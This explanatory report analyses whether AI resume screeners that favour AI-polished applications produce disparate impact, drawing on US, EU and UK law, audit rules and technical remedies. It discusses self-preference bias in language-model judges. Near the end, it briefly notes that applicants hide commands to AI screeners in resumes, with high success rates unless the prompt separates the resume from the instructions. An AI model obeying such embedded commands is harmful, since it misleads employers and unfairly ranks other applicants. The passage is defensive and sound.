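Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications from each of two groups that are equally qualified. In group A, 70% of applicants polish their applications with AI, and in group B 45% do. The screener passes 30% of polished applications and 15% of plain ones, whichever group they come from. Each group's pass rate is:

Pass rate = share with AI × polished pass rate + share without AI × plain pass rate

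Group A: 0.70 × 30% + 0.30 × 15% = 25.5%, or 510 people

Group B: 0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 15% = 21.75%, or 435 people

The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 21.75 ÷ 25.5, or 0.85. Under the four-fifths rule in the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. This screener's ratio is above that threshold, even though polish doubles an applicant's chance.

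The gap is still too large to put down to chance. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

z = (rate A − rate B) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)]

Here *p* is the overall pass rate, 23.6%, and each *n* is 2,000. The result is about 2.8, above the conventional cut-off of 1.96.

| Pass rate for plain applications | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
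| 15% | 25.5% | 21.75% | 0.85 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 22.5% | 16.25% | 0.72 | 5.0 |

If the screener passes only 5% of plain applications, the ratio falls to 0.72, which fails the 0.80 threshold. With these shares of AI users, the ratio drops below 0.80 only if polish multiplies an applicant's chance of passing by more than about 2.8.

Even if the screener rejected every plain application, the ratio could not fall below the share of group B that uses AI divided by the share of group A that does, which is 0.64 in this example. The corresponding figure for women and men in Pew's survey is 0.94, so if chatbot use is a fair guide to who polishes applications, polish alone could not make a screener fail the four-fifths rule by sex.

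A ratio of 0.85 doesn't necessarily defeat a disparate-impact claim. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court allowed a claim to proceed on statistical significance without also requiring a violation of the four-fifths rule. That may help plaintiffs when there are thousands of applicants. With the same pass rates but only 200 applicants in each group, which is still more than most vacancies draw, z would be 0.9 in the first row and 1.6 in the second, so neither gap would be statistically significant.

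The calculation also assumes that the groups differ only in AI use. In a real case, the employer would argue that they differ in experience or qualifications, and the claimant would have to rule that out.

An employer could also argue that anyone can polish an application with free AI tools. In *Garcia v. Spun Steak Co.* (1993), a federal appeals court rejected bilingual workers' challenge to an English-only workplace rule, partly because they could readily follow it. The comparison is imperfect because Spun Steak's workers knew the rule, while employers seldom tell applicants that a screener scores polished prose higher, and some ask them not to use AI.

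### When pooling hides a disparity

A claimant could overcome small sample sizes by combining data from many vacancies, but combining them carelessly can hide a disparity. Suppose the employer with the 0.72 ratio also fills a second job, where the screener passes half of each group's applicants. If each group again sends 2,000 applications, the pass rates over both jobs are 36.3% and 33.1%, a ratio of 0.91, even though the ratio for the first job is still 0.72.

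*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The applicants were screened by pymetrics, a company that used online games to assess them. Across all positions, its software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the lowest rate, for Black applicants, to the highest, for white applicants, is 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

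The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant after they corrected for running hundreds of tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Further recommendations if rates had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

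The percentages cover only positions where enough applicants had stated their race. Most applicants had not, so the researchers think they underestimated the problem. Without the correction for multiple tests, the share of positions with adverse impact rises to 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives a simple example of how an average can hide disparities. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out when the results are combined.

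The games contained no writing, so the study is not evidence about polish, but its lesson about measurement still applies. A preference for polish could matter a lot for office jobs and hardly at all for warehouse jobs, and a vendor's overall ratio might hide the effect. Analysts can address this and still benefit from large numbers by using, for example, a Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the groups within each job and then combines those comparisons.

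Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4% of applicants to ten positions were recommended for none of them, a larger share than independent decisions would produce. If many employers use screeners that favor polished applications, Nell's losses could accumulate in a similar way. Title VII applies to each employer's practice separately, so a small disadvantage at each of forty employers may not support a case against any of them.

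### Justifying the preference, or removing it

If Nell proves a disparity, the employer has to show that polished writing is relevant to the job. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. Such a rule may exclude more women than men, and it is lawful only if the business needs it, as a warehouse might but an accounts office would not.

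An employer hiring a press officer could probably defend a preference for clear writing, although it would have to explain why it inferred the skill from a document that a machine may have written. The defence is weaker for a transport coordinator. The employer might argue that coordinators write to drivers and customers all day, but it would need evidence that CV prose predicts how well they do this. The Freelancer.com studies suggest that employers can learn less about an applicant from a polished application than they once could. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected an employer's tests because the study linking them to job performance was too flawed to justify them.

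Nell's best argument may come at the last step, which concerns less discriminatory alternatives, because adding a line to the prompt telling the model to ignore wording costs almost nothing. In the invented case with a ratio of 0.72, a change that halved the gap in pass rates between polished and plain applications would raise the ratio to 0.88, if the pass rate for polished ones stayed at 30%.

Even if the new prompt costs little, the claimant has to show that it reduces the disparity and that the screener still identifies good candidates. Instructions of this kind do not always work, and the most direct evidence on both points would be a paired test of the employer's own screener, with and without the extra line. Courts differ on how closely an alternative must match the original practice's effectiveness. Because the employer's refusal to adopt the alternative is part of the legal test,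 it would also help if the claimant had sent the employer the results and been refused.

Employers sometimes worry that changing a selection method to help one group is itself discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing the racial breakdown of the results. It seems much safer for an employer to adopt a neutral instruction for all applicants before it scores anyone. The employer would have a good reason for the instruction even if all groups used AI equally.

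### Federal enforcement since 2025

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The EEOC enforces Title VII, so applicants can no longer count on the public body most likely to investigate a screener. They must still file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days of the alleged discrimination, before they can sue under Title VII, but they can sue without its support.

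On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) went further and concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the office found that they pressured employers into racial discrimination. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes three changes that the opinion would make to the usual test:

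- An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
- The claimant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors or other practices.
- Any alternative would have to be equally effective for the employer.

The first change would make a claim about polish hard to win, since an employer can nearly always say that good writing is helpful. The second might defeat the claim entirely, because unequal access to AI tools is an outside factor in the same sense as unequal schooling was in *Griggs*. It is unclear whether the claim in *Griggs* would have succeeded under a strict version of this rule. The third change matters less if a new prompt does leave the screener as accurate as before.

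National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* similarly treats it as a statement of executive policy that does not by itself change the law. Lawyers disagree about which agencies it binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which requested it, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. Either way, a judge hearing Nell's case can disagree with the opinion.

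The four-fifths rule may soon lose its federal source. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal, for review, to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, presumably the Uniform Guidelines. After withdrawal, courts could still consider selection rates and significance tests, but employers would have less reason to calculate them voluntarily.

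### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private case about AI screening is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software without success. In 2024 the court let his claims against Workday proceed, on the theory that a vendor can act as an agent of the employers that use its tools. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did.

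On November 10, 2026, Workday made two filings to try to stop applicants from suing as a group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). One opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says could include millions of applicants. The other asks the judge to dissolve the age group, whose members would then have to sue individually (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

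Workday's arguments show the objections that a claim about polished applications would face, although this case is not about polish. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. Its customers choose which features to turn on. The data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. Workday also says applicants reported the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

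That last comparison of outcomes among people who joined a lawsuit is fairly weak evidence of whether a feature changed anyone's chances, because most applications everywhere end in rejection or silence. The arguments about missing data are more serious. Nell would need to know that a screener had scored her, how it treated her age group, and which applicants had used AI, which employers don't usually record.

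The case could still help people like her. If the court keeps the group together, applicants can share the cost of experts who might test a screener properly. Few applicants could afford such an expert alone.

### State and city laws

Older applicants in California are better off bringing a claim under state law. The state's Fair Employment and Housing Act expressly allows disparate-impact claims about age, and state regulations in force since October 2025 apply the Act's rules to automated hiring systems. In *Mobley*, the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

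An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 bans employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The amendment does not mention writing style, but it also forbids using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups, which comes close to recognising that a screener can detect class and neighbourhood.

New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, while federal agencies were withdrawing theirs. New Jersey's rules cover lending and employment and discuss automated tools. Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on October 1, 2026, and Mills reports that it bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. An employer there could not answer a claim from Nell by saying that the preference for Paula came from the model and not the company.

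Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature postponed it to June 2026. It then appears to have replaced that duty with narrower ones, mostly about notices and explanations, starting in January 2027. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime.

None of these laws makes poverty or the lack of an AI writing tool a protected trait in hiring. They make it easier to bring a claim about age, race or disability, but the claimant still has to show that being poor or lacking the tool is linked to one of those traits.

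Under Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation, per day.

### Loans

If Nell applied for a loan to buy her own van, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) would apply, since it covers business loans as well as personal ones. Unlike Title VII, it prohibits discrimination based on income from a public assistance programme, which is the closest federal discrimination law comes to protecting people for being poor. An applicant on benefits who could not afford a writing tool might have had a natural disparate-impact claim against a lender whose screener favoured polished applications.

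That claim has become much harder to bring. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements ECOA and had long recognised it. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29, 2026. They say the bureau has eliminated or narrowed three long-standing protections, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. It is the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

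The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA itself allows disparate-impact claims, so a borrower could still argue that it does. Such claims have a firmer legal basis for home loans, because the Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. That Act would not cover a loan for Nell's van.

Loan applicants have one advantage over job applicants. A lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific main reasons, such as "insufficient income", or say that the applicant can ask for them. If the lender's screener had marked down a plainly written business plan, the lender would have to say something about the plan, which might reveal the problem.

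### Universities and research funders

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all American universities. It does not cover discrimination by income. Federal regulations under Title VI once covered practices with discriminatory effects, but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce them.

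After *Sandoval*, a student could complain about an essay screener's effects only to the government. The Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations under Title VI in December 2025, and the current administration is unlikely to take up such a complaint under other agencies' regulations. In practice, a rejected applicant would need proof that the university meant to discriminate by race or national origin, and the choice of software that scores grammar is not such proof.

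Disability law again offers more protection. Universities must make reasonable modifications for disabled applicants, so a student with dyslexia could ask to have a person read their essay or for permission to use a writing tool.

Disparate-impact law is even harder to apply to research funding. Title VI covers organisations that receive federal money, but not federal agencies such as NIH and NSF when they decide whom to fund. A constitutional claim against an agency would require proof of intent to discriminate. Title VI also doesn't cover private foundations that take no federal money. If such a foundation used an AI screener that rejected every plainly written proposal, American discrimination law would probably not address the effect on scientists who write in a second language.

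### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

European law calls the same idea indirect discrimination. Under EU directives, it occurs when an apparently neutral criterion would put people in a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. In employment, the protected traits include sex, ethnic origin, age and disability. EU law has no four-fifths rule, and claimants can rely on evidence other than statistics.

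This suits a claim about polish fairly well. The word "would" lets a claimant argue from how a screener is likely to behave, so a paired test and figures on AI use by age might be enough to make the employer justify itself. Necessity is also hard to prove if a simple change of prompt would be enough. National law sometimes goes further. French law forbids discrimination because of a person's vulnerable economic situation, but only where the employer can see it or knows of it, and a CV seldom reveals it.

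Evidence is still hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else or on what criteria. It added that a refusal to disclose anything may count against the employer.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar test. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants had passed a promotion exam much less often than others, and nobody could explain why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the exam put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered it themselves, but did not have to explain the disadvantage. A claimant facing an AI screener could therefore start from unequal pass rates without first proving that polish caused them, although that proof would help when the employer tried to justify the screener.

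Disabled applicants in Britain can also ask for adjustments. In *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), an applicant with Asperger's syndrome won her case after the employer refused to let her answer a multiple-choice test in short written sentences. Poverty, by contrast, is not a protected characteristic. Public bodies in Scotland and Wales must consider how their major decisions could reduce socio-economic disadvantage, but individuals cannot sue them under that duty.

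The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply even if no one brings a claim. Its high-risk category includes systems that filter job applications, decide university admissions or assess creditworthiness. Developers will have to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and employers will have to arrange human oversight. Bommasani and colleagues give August 2, 2026 as the starting date, as in the original Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and Parliament and the member states backed December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind, so employers should probably plan for that date.

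### Whether a required audit would detect the preference

An audit under New York City's law would probably miss a preference for polish, because it compares results only by sex and by race or ethnicity. It doesn't record who used an AI tool, and it leaves out age and disability, which are more strongly linked to polish. In the invented case, an auditor would report only a ratio of 0.85, so readers of the summary wouldn't learn that polish had doubled an applicant's chance. If both groups used AI equally, the ratio would be 1.00, but Nell would be just as badly off.

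Another weakness of the city's method is that it ignores the employer's threshold. When a tool gives scores, the auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of ten points, that polish adds five, and that 70% of one group and 45% of the other polish their applications. The published audit would show a ratio of about 0.91 between the groups' shares, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top 1% of applicants, the ratio between the groups' interview rates is about 0.76, which fails it.

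Pooling jobs could dilute the result further. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance does not address whether auditors should calculate ratios across all jobs or for each one. They recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately. This would be a clear improvement, but the ratios would still compare groups, not writing styles.

Many employers may never produce an audit, because they decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

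The AI Act's checks could in principle be broader because they cover accuracy as well as bias, and a screener whose decision changes when only the wording changes is not very accurate. But the Act does not mention polish, and a developer could comply without testing for its effect.

California does not require an audit, but its regulations give employers a reason to test for bias carefully. When an applicant brings a claim, the quality and recency of the employer's anti-bias testing are relevant, as are its results and the employer's response to them. An employer could cite a paired test in its defense if it had then fixed the prompt, but if it had found the preference and left it alone, the same test could be strong evidence for the applicant.

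## Reducing the preference without retraining the model

An employer that buys a screener usually cannot alter the model inside it, but it can change the instructions, add other models, or change what the model reads. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, adding one instruction to the prompt reduced the preference sharply for one model and much less for two others. The two-ticket scheme, in which the employer rewrites every application itself, has a mathematical guarantee, but its only test used a word-matching program as the screener. Asking for facts in a fixed form leaves less wording to judge but introduces new errors.

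### An instruction to ignore authorship

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies on three of their models. In the first, they instructed the screener not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a résumé, and to focus only on "the quality of the content". In the second, two small models voted alongside the screener. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each screener chose a summary it had written than the applicant's, after adjustment for style.

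| Screener | Original prompt | With the instruction | With two small models voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction adds almost nothing to the cost of a screening run. With it, LLaMA chose its own text about 65% of the time, down from about 90%, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek still chose theirs about 80% of the time. An employer therefore can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

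The instruction's wording may be part of the problem. Xu and colleagues define quality in a way that is close to polish, and a model could easily interpret "quality of the content" the same way. Rewarding Paula's smoother sentence would then follow from the instruction. An employer could try naming what the screener should disregard (wording, tone, fluency, layout) and adding that two applications with the same facts should get the same score. The revised instruction needs its own paired test.

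It also needs a test of accuracy, because changing a prompt can affect more than the bias. In Chen and Xiao's study, changing only the prompt format moved one model's validity by 16 percentage points. Xu and colleagues report no accuracy figures for either remedy. Their design could not have produced any, because both summaries in a pair described the same person, so there was no right choice.

### Voting with two small models

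The missing accuracy figures matter more for the vote. The original screener voted alongside two small models, LLaMA 3.2-1B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, and the majority decided. Xu and colleagues chose the small models because they showed little self-preference, but the models' choices were also close to random, with a pseudo-R² of 0.005 for the 1B model and 0.059 for the 3B model.

Suppose that both small models simply flip coins. When they disagree, the large model has the deciding vote and its preference counts in full. When they agree, they outvote it or make its vote unnecessary, and the result favours neither text on average. So:

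Gap after voting = (1 − chance that the small models agree) × gap before voting

Two independent coin flips agree half the time, so they would halve any gap. GPT-4o's gap would fall from 82 to 41, LLaMA's from 79 to about 40, and DeepSeek's from 72 to 36. This halving accounts for 71% to 84% of the reported improvement. The calculation is approximate because the published gaps come from a regression, not raw counts.

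Even the rest of the improvement could be noise. If the small models agreed 63% of the time instead of 50%, GPT-4o's gap would fall to the reported 30. Agreement rates of 71% and 60% would produce the results for LLaMA and DeepSeek respectively. Two related models could easily agree that often if, for example, both tended to pick whichever text came first. Xu and colleagues put the texts in random order, so this tendency would favour neither author.

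Adding random votes to a panel dilutes a screener's good judgements as much as its bad ones. Castleman and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified candidate in 96% of unequal pairs on average. If two models that chose at random joined its panel, the rate would fall to about 73%. Small models might do better than chance, but probably not by much. Castleman and colleagues also found that validity generally improves with model size, and in Chen and Xiao's test the 3B model ranked the stronger candidate higher in only 55% of pairs.

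Replacing the small models with capable ones would protect accuracy, but a majority vote strengthens any preference the models share. If three models each independently chose the polished text 90% of the time, the majority would choose it 97% of the time.

### Choosing a different screener

An employer can also compare screeners before buying one. Pagan and colleagues measured how consistently nine models favoured particular writing tools. Each model scored letters from eleven tools for each candidate, and the researchers ranked the tools by score. They then averaged each tool's rank across candidates and added up how far these averages were from the middle rank. The total would be near 0 for a screener with no consistent favourites and 30 for one that always ranked the tools in the same order.

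When the screeners read the CV and the letter together, the totals ran from 6.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 14.9 for DeepSeek V3.2. When they read only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the worst of the nine, at 11.2. The employer should therefore compare screeners on the documents it collects. It should also include applications written without AI.

A buyer may not have to trade accuracy for fairness. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several language models with a model built for hiring and concluded that a well-designed model can do well on both. But it measured demographic bias, so a screener that passes that kind of test could still favour polished applications.

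### How the two-ticket scheme works

In Cohen and colleagues' method, the employer leaves the screener unchanged and has a language model rewrite every résumé. The employer scores both versions and keeps the higher score, so an applicant whose original résumé fails can still pass on the rewrite.

In their mathematical model, a writing tool changes only the style of a résumé *x*, and the new style is random, with a distribution that depends on the tool. A fixed scorer *s* scores each résumé, and better features never lower the score. An applicant passes if the score reaches a threshold τ. Two groups are equally qualified, but one has a better tool, meaning that its rewrite of any résumé is at least as likely to reach any given score as the other tool's rewrite. Applicants submit whichever of their versions scores higher, and the employer can't tell which applicants used which tool.

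The employer sets the threshold under a strict condition, called no false positives:

Choose τ to maximise P(pass | qualified), subject to P(pass | unqualified) = 0

The threshold is then just above the highest score an unqualified applicant can reach. This suits an employer with so many applicants that it would rather miss qualified people than interview unqualified ones.

Write *A*(*x*) for the applicant's own rewrite and *E*(*x*) for the employer's. An applicant fails only if all the versions fail, so:

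P(pass) = 1 − 1[*s*(*x*) < τ] × P(*s*(*A*(*x*)) < τ) × P(*s*(*E*(*x*)) < τ)

The term 1[*s*(*x*) < τ] equals 1 if the plain résumé falls short and 0 if it passes unaided. Let Δ₁(*x*) be the difference in the chance of passing between two people with the same résumé and different tools under ordinary screening, and Δ₂(*x*) the difference under the two-ticket scheme. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is that, if the threshold stays the same:

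Δ₂(*x*) ≤ Δ₁(*x*) for every résumé *x*

The reason is visible in the formula. The employer's rewrite multiplies both applicants' chances of failing by the same number, so it multiplies the difference between them by that number too:

Δ₂(*x*) = P(*s*(*E*(*x*)) < τ) × Δ₁(*x*)

Qualified applicants in both groups also pass at least as often as before.

The threshold is sure to stay the same if the employer's tool is no better than the best tool applicants have. With a better tool, the employer could raise an unqualified applicant's score higher than any unqualified applicant could have raised their own. The employer would then have to raise the threshold, and the theorem would no longer apply.

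### Nell and Paula with more tickets

Suppose Nell's and Paula's plain CVs both score 74 and the threshold is 80. Paula's tool has a 60% chance of producing a version that passes, and the employer's tool has a 50% chance. Under ordinary screening, Paula passes 60% of the time and Nell never does. If the employer rewrites each CV once, Nell passes 50% of the time. Paula fails only if her own version and the employer's both fail, which happens 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, so she passes 80% of the time.

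The employer could go on rewriting and keep the best score each time.

| Rewrites by the employer | Nell passes | Paula passes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 15 |
| 5 | 97% | 99% | 2 |

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. After *n* rewrites, an applicant's chance of passing approaches a fixed outcome *o*, either 0 or 1, that depends on the résumé and the employer's tool but not on the applicant's group:

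|P(pass after *n* rewrites) − *o*| ≤ *C* × *k*ⁿ, with *k* < 1

*C* is a constant. This result requires the employer's tool to be at least as good as the best tool applicants have, but the guarantee of an unchanged threshold requires it to be no better than that tool. Both can hold at once only if the two tools are equally good, which nobody could arrange precisely.

The calculation also assumes that each rewrite is independent of the others. In the researchers' tests, a second rewrite changed a résumé much less than the first. If one model's successive versions of Nell's CV are nearly identical, five rewrites will help her little more than one.

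In the example, the average pass rate for the two women rises from 30% to 65% after one rewrite. If the employer has no more interview slots than before, it has to raise the threshold, so some applicants who would have passed will now fail. The scheme might still narrow the gap, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### The résumé experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme in the hiring simulation described earlier and gave the employer GPT-4o, the same tool that the better-equipped half of the applicants had. Half the résumés came from project managers and half from designers, and applicants counted as qualified if they had the occupation the job called for. They averaged the results over 500 random splits of the data, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it.

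| Other half's tool | Job | Qualified applicants who pass, ordinary → two-ticket | Gap in points, ordinary → two-ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Product manager | 11% → 14% | 10 → 5 |
| None | UX designer | 22% → 38% | 27 → 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Product manager | 9% → 11% | 9 → 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | UX designer | 26% → 30% | 15 → 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Product manager | 12% → 13% | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | UX designer | 33% → 36% | 0 → −1 |

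The scheme helped most where the other half of the applicants had no tool, as in Nell's case. For the design job, it almost closed the gap. The published figures for that row are slightly inconsistent, since a 22% pass rate among the qualified would limit accuracy to 61%, but the paper reports 63.3%. The 22 and the 27 may have been swapped. Either way, applicants with GPT-4o gained no more than about three points, while those without a tool gained more than 20.

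Accuracy rose as well, from 63.3% to 68.9% for the design job and from 54.8% to 56.3% for the manager job. Both figures for the manager job are not far above the 50% an employer would have scored by rejecting everyone.

The experiment only approximated the theory because the researchers could not set false positives to zero. They used the lowest rate above zero, which averaged 0.4% or less on the résumés that set the threshold. In a check with GPT-4o-mini, the threshold rose from 84.3 to 86.1 under the scheme. They call this difference non-significant, though their margin of error is less than a tenth of a point. When they also randomized who had a tool, the rise shrank to about half a point.

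The scorer only matched words, so it is still unknown whether the scheme offsets a language model's preference. Trying the scheme on 10,000 short résumés would cost roughly $60 for rewriting at the GPT-4o prices in the paper, plus the cost of scoring everything twice.

### When the rewrite goes wrong

The second ticket helps less if the screener prefers another model's style to the rewriting model's, because the rewrite may then seldom reach the threshold. If it succeeds 10% of the time instead of 50%, Nell passes 10% of the time and Paula 64%, and the gap is 54 points instead of 30. Using the same model to rewrite and screen doesn't reliably prevent this, because GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's and LLaMA's revised summaries to its own. An employer should have several models rewrite a sample of old applications and see which versions its screener scores highest.

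Invented facts are a more serious problem, because the scheme keeps the higher-scoring version of a CV and a false qualification raises the score. The risk grows with the number of rewrites. If 2% of rewrites add a false qualification, an applicant whose CV goes through ten independent rewrites has an 18% chance of getting at least one. Unqualified people could then pass, which would violate the theorem's condition. Nell might also have to explain in an interview a claim that she never made.

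Cohen and colleagues wrote their prompt in the applicant's voice. It told the model not to add facts and warned that the applicant "will be punished" for lying. ChatGPT had earlier turned the designer's résumé into a project manager's, but this prompt produced a tidier account of the skills already listed. The researchers inspected only a sample of the outputs, so an employer should run the same fact check as in a paired test and discard any rewrite that fails it. The employer should show recruiters only what the applicant wrote.

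Some applicants hide commands to AI screeners in their résumés. A second model that rewrites résumés could also follow these commands, so it needs the same protection as the screener. Roy and colleagues found that such commands succeeded up to about 96% of the time without protection, and less than 6% of the time when the prompt clearly separated the résumé from the instructions.

### Scoring only the rewrite

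Paula keeps an advantage under the two-ticket scheme because her own version still counts. The employer could instead score only its own rewrite. Under Cohen and colleagues' assumptions, that would remove the gap at once, since the employer's tool would replace each applicant's style. In the example, Nell and Paula would both pass 50% of the time. But anyone whose original would have scored higher than the rewrite would do worse, which is why the researchers keep both versions.

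An experiment outside hiring suggests that a common style may not be enough to remove the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages, then judge their own answers against other models'. They focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, which made the judge less likely to prefer that answer. People who compared 500 original and altered answers rated them equal in quality, so the judge was probably reacting to familiar wording. The researchers then had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected this to reduce the bias further, but the bias grew. With no difference in style, the judge seems to have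 favoured the answer it agreed with.

A CV doesn't contain an answer for a screener to agree or disagree with. If CVs are rewritten in a common style, a screener that turns to their substance is doing what an employer wants, provided the substance is true. But the rewrite would preserve an inflated claim such as "led fleet operations", and the claim might then count for more.

### Extracting the facts first

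An employer can go further and remove the prose. One program reads the application and fills in a fixed form, and the screener receives only the form. Nell's and Paula's sentences about the vans should both become something like "vehicle scheduling, 12 vans". Recruitment software already does something similar. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) describes language models that extract a person's role, skills, credentials and education from a résumé and produce a short standard text to match with jobs.

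The preference can return through the extraction step. If the extractor doesn't recognise that "did the rota for 12 vans" means scheduling, Nell loses a whole qualification instead of a few points for style. Suppose that a CV has ten relevant facts, each worth four points, and that the extractor finds 95% of them in polished text and 90% in plain text. The polished version would still score two points higher on average.

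Researchers do check extraction for errors, but mostly for other purposes. *JobHop v2* (2026), a dataset of career histories taken from résumés, tests extraction on 200 résumés that people had labelled by hand. Part of its score is a penalty for finding the wrong number of jobs:

Penalty factor = max(0.5, 1 − 0.3 × |true number − number found| ÷ the larger of the two)

An extractor that finds four jobs out of five gets a factor of 0.94. That is reasonable for a dataset about careers in general, but the job it misses may be the one that qualifies the applicant. An employer should count missed qualifications separately for plain and polished versions of the same CVs.

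Chen and Xiao's study comes closest to testing scoring from facts. Alongside the language models, they ran a simple program that looked for required skills, tasks and years of experience and added them up. It ranked every unequal pair correctly, and its decisions never changed when the presentation did. The researchers treat this only as a check on their materials, because they had built the résumés to keep the phrases the program looks for. Nell's CV would not be written to include those phrases.

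Having the screener itself mark each qualification on a rubric is a milder version of the same idea. But in Roy and colleagues' experiment, some models using a rubric often failed to detect that a required qualification was missing.

### Asking the applicant directly

The applicant can fill in the form instead. Answers to questions like "Have you used stock-control software? Which product, and for how long?" leave little to polish, and no extractor has to guess what Nell meant. The form also prompts applicants for facts they left out, which the other remedies don't do. Nell forgot to mention the software, and a rewriting tool that isn't allowed to add facts can't supply it.

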